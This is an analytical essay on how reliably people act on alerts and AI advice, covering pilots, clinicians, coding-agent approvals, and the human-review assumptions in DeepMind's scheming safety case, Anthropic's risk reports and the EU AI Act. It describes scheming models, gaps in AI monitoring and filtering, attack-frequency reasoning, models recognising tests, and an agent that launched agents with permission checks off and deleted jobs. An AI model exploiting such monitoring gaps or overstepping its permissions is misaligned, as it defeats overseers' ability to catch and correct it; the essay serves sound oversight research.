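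Other physicians have gained little from having good advice available. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

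The largest field study comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool that uses an OpenAI model to check each stage of a patient's visit. If it finds a serious problem, it shows a red alert, which the clinician must acknowledge but need not act on. Penda randomly gave about half its clinicians access to the tool. For the others, the tool ran silently, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have received.

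In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left serious problems uncorrected only slightly less often than those who did not. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good. It then coached clinicians, had respected colleagues promote the tool, and showed each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they compared with their peers. The rate of unresolved alerts fell substantially.

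Over the whole study, which covered 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Independent physicians assessed the errors from a sample of the records without knowing who had used the tool. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they reported feeling better. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

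Clinicians neglected some alerts because of when they arrived. Some clinicians wrote up a visit only after the patient had left to collect medicine, so the alert came too late. In early tests, clinicians also found it awkward to reverse a plan they had already explained to the patient. The Tupolev's crew over Überlingen were in a similar position, because they had already accepted the controller's instruction when the advisory came.

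### Were the overrides justified?

Hospital alerts about drug interactions are the closest medical equivalent of a resolution advisory. They warn automatically about a specific danger, and the clinician can override them. Many use fixed rules rather than machine learning. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined the results of earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of these alerts, with rates from 55.4% to 95.7% in individual studies. Estimates of how many overrides were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%, so we can tell very little from the override rate alone about how much protection patients lost.

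Clinicians are right to override many alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre later cut the number of alerts by 75%, and clinicians accepted more of them. However, Pharmaceutical Press reports override rates of up to 74% even for alerts about serious reactions that had a strong clinical basis.

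As with pilots, the average hides large differences between situations. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts overall, but 60% when the patient had already had such a drug and, by subtraction, about 4% when the patient had not. They may have reasoned that patients who had already had the drug had tolerated it. If that was usually right, most of the overrides did little harm, but the override rates cannot show whether it was.

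The response also depends on how insistent the alert is. In a hospital system described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped about 1%. The three types of alert covered different kinds of problem, so the difference is not entirely due to how insistent the alerts were.

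### Do people and AI do better together?

The two failures can outweigh the benefit of having a second judge. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses were in decision tasks, while teams did better at creating content. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss, which left open whether newer AI systems had solved the problem.

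The same researchers have since published a successor that updates itself as new studies appear, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. It covers only generative AI, and almost none of its 420 papers were in the 2024 analysis. Both analyses express differences in standard deviations:

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human with AI, against human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
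| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The shortfall has therefore persisted with generative AI. It is unclear whether the shortfall has grown, because the 2026 figure is uncertain (−0.52 to −0.18) and the experiments differ widely. AI agents searched for studies and extracted the data for the new analysis, and the researchers made only small checks.

A decision task from the 2024 analysis shows how the loss can arise. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. Suppose someone took the AI's answer in 78% of cases, chosen at random, and used their own answer in the rest:

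0.78 × 73% + 0.22 × 55% = 69%

People could have reached this result without being able to tell when the AI was wrong, an ability that a safety argument based on error detection requires.

A better AI system can also make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which recruiters with higher-quality AI evaluated CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with deliberately imperfect AI. A calculation that assumes a fixed response probability may therefore overestimate the safety gained by improving the system and keeping the same human check.

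These comparisons measure average performance, not safety. A reviewer who rejects some good advice but also stops a rare catastrophic error could lower average performance and still be worth having. But the meta-analyses show that adding a person does not automatically add protection.

### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and can take actions on a computer, such as running commands or deleting files. Coding agents often ask the user for permission before taking such an action. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, says in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

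Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This does not prove that users are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who notices. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

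Anthropic published these figures to justify a product change that replaced most permission requests with the classifier. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful, but they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. The article also does not report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point, so testers with long sessions may have differed in other ways. The 13.6% is therefore a rough estimate, but even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss about 59% of them.

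The same article reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. People evidently do object when they have something substantial to consider. However, a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% does not measure how well people detect danger.

People may overestimate how closely they check. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and compared how they review an agent's code with how they approve its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This gap is serious because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in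 the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not.

People may also review AI agents' code less carefully as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews, made by 400 people over seven months, of changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% between the least and most experienced stages. In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study did not measure its quality.

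### The cockpit and AI oversight compared

The table shows whether the evidence from pilots is likely to be optimistic (people who oversee AI would probably do worse than pilots) or pessimistic (they would probably do better).

| | Airline pilots | People who oversee AI | Pilot evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 15 to 35 seconds | Often minutes or hours | Pessimistic |
| Specificity of advice | A vertical speed to fly | Anything from one command to a long report | Optimistic |
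| Training | Simulator practice and a clear rule | Often no training in oversight | Optimistic |
| Frequency | One advisory in about 7,259 flight hours | Up to hundreds of requests a day | Optimistic |
| Feedback | Rare and slow | Can be fast, but often missing | Pessimistic, if people get it |
| Independent check | Possible but unreliable, and not required | Essential, and often difficult | Optimistic |

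Training helped pilots when it recreated the conflicts they would face. The physicians in the Pakistan trial had learned to evaluate AI output in general, but flawed advice still misled them. They all had the same training, so the trial does not show how much worse they would have done without it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI can also erode the skills that oversight requires. For example, a programmer who leaves most of the coding to an agent gets less practice at recognising bad code.

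Pilots get little practice in responding to advisories because advisories are so rare, whereas people who approve an agent's actions get plenty of practice, nearly all of it in approving harmless requests. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers suggests that this practice makes them worse at noticing harmful ones.

The clearest advantage of AI oversight over aviation is feedback. A single airline has too few advisories to measure whether its training works, but Penda's managers could see the results of more than 8,000 model calls a day and tell each clinician how they were doing. An employer can also plant test cases, as Anthropic did, whereas nobody could safely send pilots false advisories in flight. Without such measures, feedback can be worse than in aviation; for example, a developer who approves a command that leaks a password may never find out.

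Checking the advice is often harder for an overseer than for a pilot. A pilot can misjudge the other aircraft's position by sight, but that position is a definite fact. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that much of what general-purpose AI produces has no settled standard of correctness. A summary of evidence can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead by what it leaves out. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify, so they are likely to check such output less.

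### The case against the analogy

Much AI oversight happens in an office, where a reviewer has time to read, look things up and ask a colleague. A ten-minute delay there usually does no harm, whereas a pilot can lose most of the protection an advisory offers by hesitating for ten seconds. The results of the intensive care simulation support this objection. The physicians had no time pressure and could ask for a second opinion, which has no equivalent in the cockpit. Junior physicians asked for one in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior physicians, and they stopped or escalated 94% of the unsafe recommendations.

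Doing nothing also has different consequences. Aircraft stay on course towards each other if a pilot ignores an advisory, whereas an AI agent that asks a programmer for permission waits until it gets an answer. Responding slowly to such a request is therefore safe, and most of the radar studies' findings about late and weak manoeuvres do not apply. They do apply when an AI system acts without waiting for approval and a person has to notice a problem and stop it.

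These are good reasons not to use pilot response rates as estimates for office reviewers. But people who have time to review don't always use it. In the study of code reviewers, the median time between a proposed change and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while reviewers wrote fewer comments. Yu and colleagues think the proposed changes were mostly waiting in a queue. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, and the flawed advice still lowered their scores.

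Asking questions can also help less than it seems. If the reviewer asks the AI system itself, the answer may be as wrong as the advice. The evidence on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it explained itself, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A colleague can be wrong too. In the intensive care simulation, the experimenter playing the nurse tried to talk each physician out of their decision on one of the unsafe recommendations. Two of the 38, both junior, changed their minds and let the unsafe dose go ahead.

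## What do current AI safety cases and rules assume about human response?

Developers' safety arguments and European rules rely on people to notice when an AI system misbehaves and to stop it, but they offer very little evidence of how reliably people do so. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. The company planted five transcripts of harmful AI behaviour in a day's traffic, and its monitoring system passed four on for human review. The company did not measure how well its staff deal with the cases that reach them.

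### DeepMind's case that its model could not scheme

An AI model is scheming if it covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case on this risk in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong and colleagues). It argues that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming when the company used it internally. Six outside reviewers then spent about four person-months examining the argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

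The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and where it is running. It would also need to act as covertly as the most skilled humans.
2. Tests indicate that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

The first step of this argument depends on human oversight, even though the argument concerns what the model cannot do. DeepMind reasons that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model overseen at least as closely would need the stealth of those exceptional people to succeed. The stealth required therefore depends on how much the overseers notice. If they let most flawed work through, a model with ordinary stealth could do serious damage, and tests that check only for stealth at the top human level would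 not reveal the danger.

Oversight matters even more for harm that does not involve scheming. The top-level claim in the safety case's diagram is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, with no mention of scheming. DeepMind had clarified the claim for Barrett and colleagues before the review began, and they understood the broad wording to be deliberate. The claim assumes that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. A model does not need stealth to do damage openly or by accident, so the argument depends mainly on the overseers in those cases.

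### The evidence for oversight

The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for this premise. Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper, only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees.

They also offer counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary checks failed to stop a harmful change that nobody was trying to hide.

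These two examples are weaker than they look because both were accidents, with no deception to detect, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The reviewers only briefly mention a better example, a trader at Société Générale who hid unauthorised bets behind fictitious trades until the bets cost the bank €4.9 billion in 2008. DeepMind could reply that he had exceptional stealth, but its paper does not define that term precisely enough to settle the point.

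The more serious objection is that the paper describes "default oversight" too vaguely for anyone to assess it. It does not specify who reviews the model's work, who can block it, how quickly they would act, or how a concern would reach someone with the authority to shut the model down. "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The safety case assumes that people will catch harmful actions but does not specify when or how, so it lacks what would be called a response model in collision avoidance.

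Barrett and colleagues also doubt that an AI system is similar enough to an employee for the comparison to work. It can act faster and produce more than people can realistically review, and many copies of one model may fail in the same way. Reviewers are prone to alert fatigue and to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. They may also rely on monitoring software that AI helped to write.

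One of DeepMind's own tests, of "decision sabotage", measured how people respond. Current models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected. Barrett and colleagues consider this poor evidence about stealth, because the results could also reflect persuasiveness, weak oversight or time pressure on the user. But how often people fail matters more than why they fail when judging whether they would catch a scheming model.

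DeepMind had already conceded much of this in its paper, acknowledging that AI might act faster than its overseers, have more opportunities to cause harm than an employee, or have abilities beyond human comprehension. Oversight of AI might also be weaker than oversight of staff, especially if people must review large volumes of AI-written code, and commercial pressure could weaken it further. DeepMind still expects the safety case to hold for the near future, but it does not estimate these risks or explain why they are acceptable. The company had a chance to comment on a draft of the review, and the published version contains no reply.

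The safety case may have been only a research exercise. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind relied on it when deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. They also praised it for being unusually open about its structure and weaknesses. Outsiders could find the weak premise because DeepMind had written it down.

### Human review at Anthropic

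The *Alignment Risk Update* of April 2026 covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic uses heavily for its own coding and research. It assesses risks such as the model sabotaging safety research or planting weaknesses in code, and rates the overall risk as very low, though higher than for previous models. The rating is based partly on evidence that the model is unlikely to try such things and partly on Anthropic's ability to catch it if it does.

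Most of the monitoring happens after the model has acted. Other AI models read transcripts of its work and flag suspicious ones. Filters then discard most of the flags, including 95% of those from the more thorough of two monitors. Researchers review around 50 cases a week by hand. If they find something worrying, they report it on the company's internal chat, and staff decide how much effort to put into investigating it.

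To catch and correct a harmful action, every step has to succeed:

P(corrected) = P(monitored) × P(flagged) × P(passed on) × P(recognised) × P(corrected in time)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Anthropic gives figures only for the steps that software carries out:

| Step | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|
| The more thorough monitor covers the action | Most work by the most common types of agent, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use |
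| The monitor flags it | All 5 planted transcripts, but almost none of the attacks that used an outside tester's best strategy |
| The filters pass it on to a person | 4 of the 5 planted transcripts |
| The person recognises the danger | No figure |
| Staff correct the problem in time | No figure |

The outside tester came from METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic thinks the model could not reliably exploit such weaknesses unless someone told it about them.

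Four out of five is a result from a very small sample, and a standard statistical calculation shows it is compatible with a true rate from 28% to 99%. Even if the true rate is 80%, the human steps could make a large difference. If researchers recognise 80% of the dangerous cases they see, and staff correct 80% of those in time, staff would correct only about half of the harmful actions that the monitor flags (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%).

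Anthropic acknowledges that it did not evaluate how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned behaviour or find effective remedies. It expects them to catch blatant cases but perhaps not subtle ones. In two incidents, the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but the filters did not pass them on to a person.

Because the review happens afterwards, it can help only with harm the company can undo. Anthropic makes the same point, but does not say in its description of the monitoring how long a harmful action typically goes unnoticed.

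Anthropic also relies on employees to check what their own AI agents produce. It says these employees do not blindly trust the model and know its common mistakes. That is plausible, but the company gives no detection rate for these checks either. Its paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their coding sessions. Anthropic's researchers may well do better, but the testers' result is a good reason not to assume that they do.

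### Does a second attack give a second chance?

Weak detection would matter less if a misaligned model attacked repeatedly. Anthropic expects that it would, and supports this with a calculation. Even if a model with many opportunities set its probability of attacking at each one to make exactly one attack as likely as possible, there would be a 63% chance that it attacked either never or at least twice.

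This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the 63% includes a 37% chance that the model never attacks. The chance of two or more attacks is only about 26%. Among the cases in which the model attacks at all, the share with a second attack is:

P(two or more | at least one) = 0.264 ÷ 0.632 = 42%

Anthropic reasonably adds that a model is unlikely to control its attack rate so precisely. If it attacked three times on average instead of once, the share would rise to 84%.

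But more attacks make detection more likely only if the company could notice one after missing another. If people have a 50% chance of detecting each attack, independently of the others, they have a 75% chance of detecting at least one of two. If both attacks exploit the same blind spot, the chance stays at 50%. The same problem arises in aviation when the conditions that lead one crew to ignore an advisory also affect the other crew.

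### When nothing reaches the reviewer

In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) states that researchers were still reviewing about 50 cases a week. If flags increase with AI use but the number of reviews stays the same, the filters will have to discard a larger share of flags.

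The blog also describes an incident that the reviewers could not have caught, because the employee's AI use was neither logged nor automatically monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Outdated instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. The company discovered the agents only because of the deletion. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

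In another case, a setting intended for internal use turned off the filters for dangerous biological content in contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the setting also turned off logging, so no reviewer saw the conversations that should have been flagged. Anthropic later had an AI model search the transcripts and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

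No alert arrived in either case, so nobody ignored one. These failures resemble flights without a working TCAS II, which pilot compliance rates leave out. Similarly, a measurement of how well reviewers handle their 50 weekly cases would leave out these failures, even if it were accurate.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents and paused some high-risk training environments until someone can review them by hand. If people are slow to respond, this pause is safer than review after the event, because the environments stay paused until they do. The pause still depends on the reviewer recognising a problem.

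### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or that act as safety components in some products. Gaube and colleagues explain that Article 14 is meant to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. The developer has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

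- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor how it is working
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in the role.

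These provisions all concern what overseers are able to do. Airline pilots have comparable training, authority and controls, yet in the European radar data their responses matched the standard model for at most about a third of climb and descend advisories. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate or maximum response time. A law that covers both recruitment software and medical devices could hardly set one figure for everything, so any such limits would have to come from more specific standards.

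Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, since flawed advice still misled the trained physicians in the Pakistan trial.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. If each of them would accept 20% of false matches and their errors were independent, 4% of false matches would pass both checks. But two people comparing the same pair of similar faces will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the figure is likely to be between 4% and 20%.

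Gaube and colleagues propose a more demanding test, judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. A system could have a stop button and a trained overseer, as Article 14 requires, and still fail this test if the overseer rarely notices when to press the button.

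The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk uses from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to December 2027 at the latest and the second to August 2028.

### Aviation guidance and the international report

In a 2024 concept paper giving guidance on machine learning, the aviation regulator EASA distinguishes systems that assist a person (Level 1) from those that work with a person as a team (Level 2). Level 2 includes cooperation, in which the system carries out tasks assigned in advance, and collaboration, in which the person and the system share a goal and can redivide the work as the situation changes. A machine-learning system that advised pilots as TCAS II does would probably belong to Level 1, because the pilot would still decide and act.

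The paper asks developers to give users clear, timely explanations and to design the system so that users make fewer errors and can recover from them more easily. Its objectives are mostly qualitative, and it does not set a general response rate for users to achieve. These aims are sensible, but better explanations do not always produce better responses. In the Dallas–Fort Worth simulator experiments, changes to the traffic display had no significant effect on whether pilots complied. A pilot who has 15 seconds to avoid a collision has little time to read an explanation.

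Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about relying on people in the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to guide. They warn that AI agents' autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm, and that relying on AI can encourage automation bias. They also report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. People would then have to catch in use what the tests missed, which makes human oversight more important. Unreliable tests are also a problem for DeepMind's safety case, which depends on both the tests and the overseers.

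The table compares what these documents assume about people:

| Document | Response assumed | Evidence offered | Left unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's safety case, 2025 | Staff oversee AI at least as well as they oversee employees, and catch all but the most skilled deception | A brief comparison with past oversight of employees | Who reviews the work, what they can block, how quickly they act and how much they miss |
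| Anthropic's risk report, April 2026 | Researchers recognise serious cases among about 50 a week, and staff correct the problems | 4 of 5 planted transcripts passed on for human review | How many dangerous cases reviewers recognise, and how long detection and correction take |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers who understand the system and can stop it will do so when necessary | None, since the article only sets duties | A minimum detection rate and a maximum response time |
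| EASA's concept paper, 2024 | Users respond better when they get clear explanations at the right time | Left to the developer of each system | A general response rate that users must achieve |
| Bengio and colleagues | People may accept wrong output or intervene too late | A review of existing research | How effective oversight has to be |

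## How should human response enter a safety argument?

A safety argument should treat a person's response as a claim that needs its own evidence, a time limit and a measured success rate. In the invented case used here, the estimated share of dangerous events that end in an explosion rises from 5% in the plant's safety case to 13% once the analyst includes the ways an operator can fail.

The case concerns a chemical reactor that can overheat. An AI system reads the sensors, diagnoses the fault and advises the control-room operator either to cut the feed of raw material or to start emergency cooling. If nobody acts, the reactor explodes ten minutes after the alert. The AI system gives correct advice in 95% of dangerous events, and the safety case assumes that the operator always carries it out.

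### Stating the claim with a time limit

Emergency cooling takes four minutes to bring the temperature down, so it has to start within six. The claim could be: "When the advice is correct, the operator on duty carries it out in full within six minutes in at least 90% of dangerous events." This claim specifies who acts, what counts as acting, the deadline and the success rate. A claim that operators "supervise the AI system" specifies none of these, so no test could refute it.

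The deadline has to cover the equipment as well as the person. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats the sensors, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses as one safety function. IDHEAS-ECA, a method from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, divides the human part into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. For the reactor, the six minutes might be spent like this:

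| Part of the response | Time |
|---|---|
| Detection: notice the alert | 30 seconds |
| Understanding: check the temperature and feed readings | 2 minutes |
| Decision: choose to follow the advice | 1 minute |
| Coordination: warn the workers near the reactor | 1 minute |
| Execution: open the cooling valve | 1 minute |
| Margin | 30 seconds |

The plant can test each part separately. If workers outside usually take three minutes to answer the radio, the claim fails, and the plant can discover this without waiting for a dangerous event.

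### Estimating the outcomes for dangerous events

An operator who receives correct advice can respond in five ways. These are the invented rates for the plant:

| Outcome | What the operator does | All alerts | Dangerous events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Starts full cooling within six minutes | 97% | 90% |
| Weak | Opens the valve only partly | 1% | 3% |
| Late | Starts full cooling after the deadline | 1% | 4% |
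| None | Does nothing | 1% | 2% |
| Opposite | Increases the feed or reduces cooling | 0% | 1% |

A late response can be worse than no response, so a safety argument that treats the two as equivalent can understate the risk. Stroeve simulated two descending aircraft with ACAS Xa in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*. When both pilots responded on time, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart vertically. When one pilot never responded, the system advised the other to climb instead, and they passed 450 feet apart. When both responded but one was slow, the system reversed the slow pilot's advisory just as that pilot began to follow the original one. The other aircraft had already started to climb, and a near mid-air collision followed.

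The safety argument should use response rates for dangerous events. As the American radar data showed, an average rate overstates protection when people respond less often in the situations where responding helps most. At the plant, a dangerous event may set off several alarms at once, and cutting the feed may ruin an expensive batch. Routine alerts rarely involve either problem, so the plant should estimate the rates from simulator drills based on past accidents and near misses.

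Averages are common in other industries too. According to the NRC, its standard risk models for pressurised-water reactors give one operator action the same 2% error probability in nearly every scenario. The exceptions are some external hazards, such as earthquakes, and sequences in which analysts have found that one error makes another more likely. The NRC has used its newer method to examine this simplification.

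Situation-specific response rates can also improve the advice. Londner and Moss note that a system may tell pilots to climb because a standard response model rates that option as safer, even though pilots would be more likely to follow an instruction to descend. Suppose cutting the feed would stop 98% of overheating events and cooling would stop 90%, but operators follow 80% of instructions to cut the feed and 95% of instructions to start cooling. Advising operators to start cooling would then prevent about 86% of explosions, compared with 78% for advising them to cut the feed.

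### Two ways to fail

An explosion can follow if the operator fails to act on correct advice, or if the AI system gives wrong advice and the operator does not catch it. Let q be the share of advice that is correct, a the chance that the operator acts on correct advice, and b the chance that the operator catches wrong advice and does the right thing in time. Then:

unprevented share = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)(1 − b)

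With q = 0.95, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, this is 0.095 + 0.035 = 0.13, or 13%. The plant's figure of 5% comes from assuming that operators carry out all advice as given, which means a = 1 and b = 0.

The formula also shows which improvements would help most:

| Change | Unprevented share |
|---|---|
| No change | 13.0% |
| The operator catches 60% of wrong advice instead of 30% | 11.5% |
| The AI system is right 99% of the time | 10.6% |
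| The AI system is always right | 10.0% |
| The operator acts on 95% of correct advice | 8.3% |

Halving the operator's failures to act would prevent more explosions than a perfect AI system would. An analyst who used the 97% rate for all alerts would get 6.4%, less than half the true figure.

The formula counts every unprevented event as equally bad and leaves out false alarms. An analyst who expects the two kinds of failure to have very different consequences should weight them separately.

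### When the AI system and the operator make the same mistake

The value of b has to describe the events in which the AI system is wrong, which may also be the hardest ones for a person. Suppose that operators working alone diagnose 60% of faults correctly. It would be tempting to set b at 0.6. But half of the AI system's errors come from a faulty temperature sensor, and the operator relies on the same sensor. If operators catch none of those errors and 60% of the rest, then:

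b = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

A second person would help less than expected for the same reason. If a supervisor also caught 30% of errors, independently of the operator, the two together would catch 51%. But they share a sensor and neither can see the errors it causes, so they would catch only 42%. A second thermometer with its own wiring might therefore help more than a second person.

According to Gaube and colleagues, error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. The plant should test all three with realistic errors, since people catch extreme ones more easily.

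### If nobody responds

The analyst should also calculate the risk with no human response, to show how much the argument depends on people. Suppose the reactor has one dangerous event every ten years. If nobody responds, it explodes on average once in ten years. With the measured response, it explodes once in about 77 years. The figure in the plant's safety case is once in 200 years. The operator and the AI system together therefore reduce the risk by a factor of about 8, compared with a factor of 20 in the safety case.

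Like pilot compliance rates, a response rate measured in drills leaves out events where the alert reaches nobody. If that happens in 2% of dangerous events, the share not prevented rises from 13% to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.13 = 14.7%. A second alarm in another room might reduce this extra risk.

### How many trials a claim needs

If operators respond correctly with probability r, the chance that they do so in n independent trials in a row is rⁿ. To support a claim that r is at least 99%, with 95% confidence, the plant needs enough successful trials that a lower rate would rarely produce the same result:

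0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

The plant therefore needs 299 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number a lot:

| Claimed response rate | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

If the plant has five shift crews and each does one drill a month, it can collect 29 trials in six months, but 299 would take five years. Even then, trials with the same few people are not fully independent. Suppose ten operators do 30 trials each, and the correlation between one operator's results is 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 77 independent trials. With no failures, these would support a claim of about 96%.

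The trials also have to resemble real events. Operators who know that a drill is coming may respond faster than they would without warning, and running more such drills would not correct the error.

### What would withdraw the claim

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a safety case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. For the reactor, the plant could log when and how far the valve opens in unannounced drills and real events, and withdraw the 90% claim if 10 or more of 50 responses are not correct.

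If the true rate is 90%, the plant would wrongly withdraw the claim only about 2.5% of the time under this rule. It would detect a fall to 70% about 96% of the time, but a fall to 80% only 56% of the time. The plant can detect smaller declines by collecting more trials or accepting more false withdrawals.

Some changes, such as a new version of the AI system or a cut in night staffing, should suspend the claim even if no failures have occurred. HSE also recommends monitoring alarm frequency, operator response times, the number of nuisance alarms and operator workload. A sharp rise in alarms could be an early sign that the plant's response rate is about to fall.

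### Estimating the rate without field data

Many systems have no record of how people respond in dangerous events. Nuclear engineers have long used human reliability analysis to estimate the probability of human error from the task and its conditions. One method, SPAR-H, is widely used by industry and regulators, according to Boring and Blackman, who call it reliable and easy to use. The NRC's guide to the method has five steps:

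1. Classify the task as diagnosis, action or both.
2. Rate the conditions, using eight factors such as available time, stress, complexity and training.
3. Multiply the basic error probability by a number for each factor.
4. Adjust for dependence on earlier errors.
5. Apply a minimum value, so that the result does not become unrealistically low.

An online summary, *SPAR-H*, gives the basic error probabilities as 1 in 100 for diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for action. The reactor operator has to do both. Suppose the analyst rates the time for diagnosis as barely adequate, which multiplies the error probability by 10, and stress as high throughout, which multiplies it by 2:

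- Diagnosis: 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2
- Action: 0.001 × 2 = 0.002

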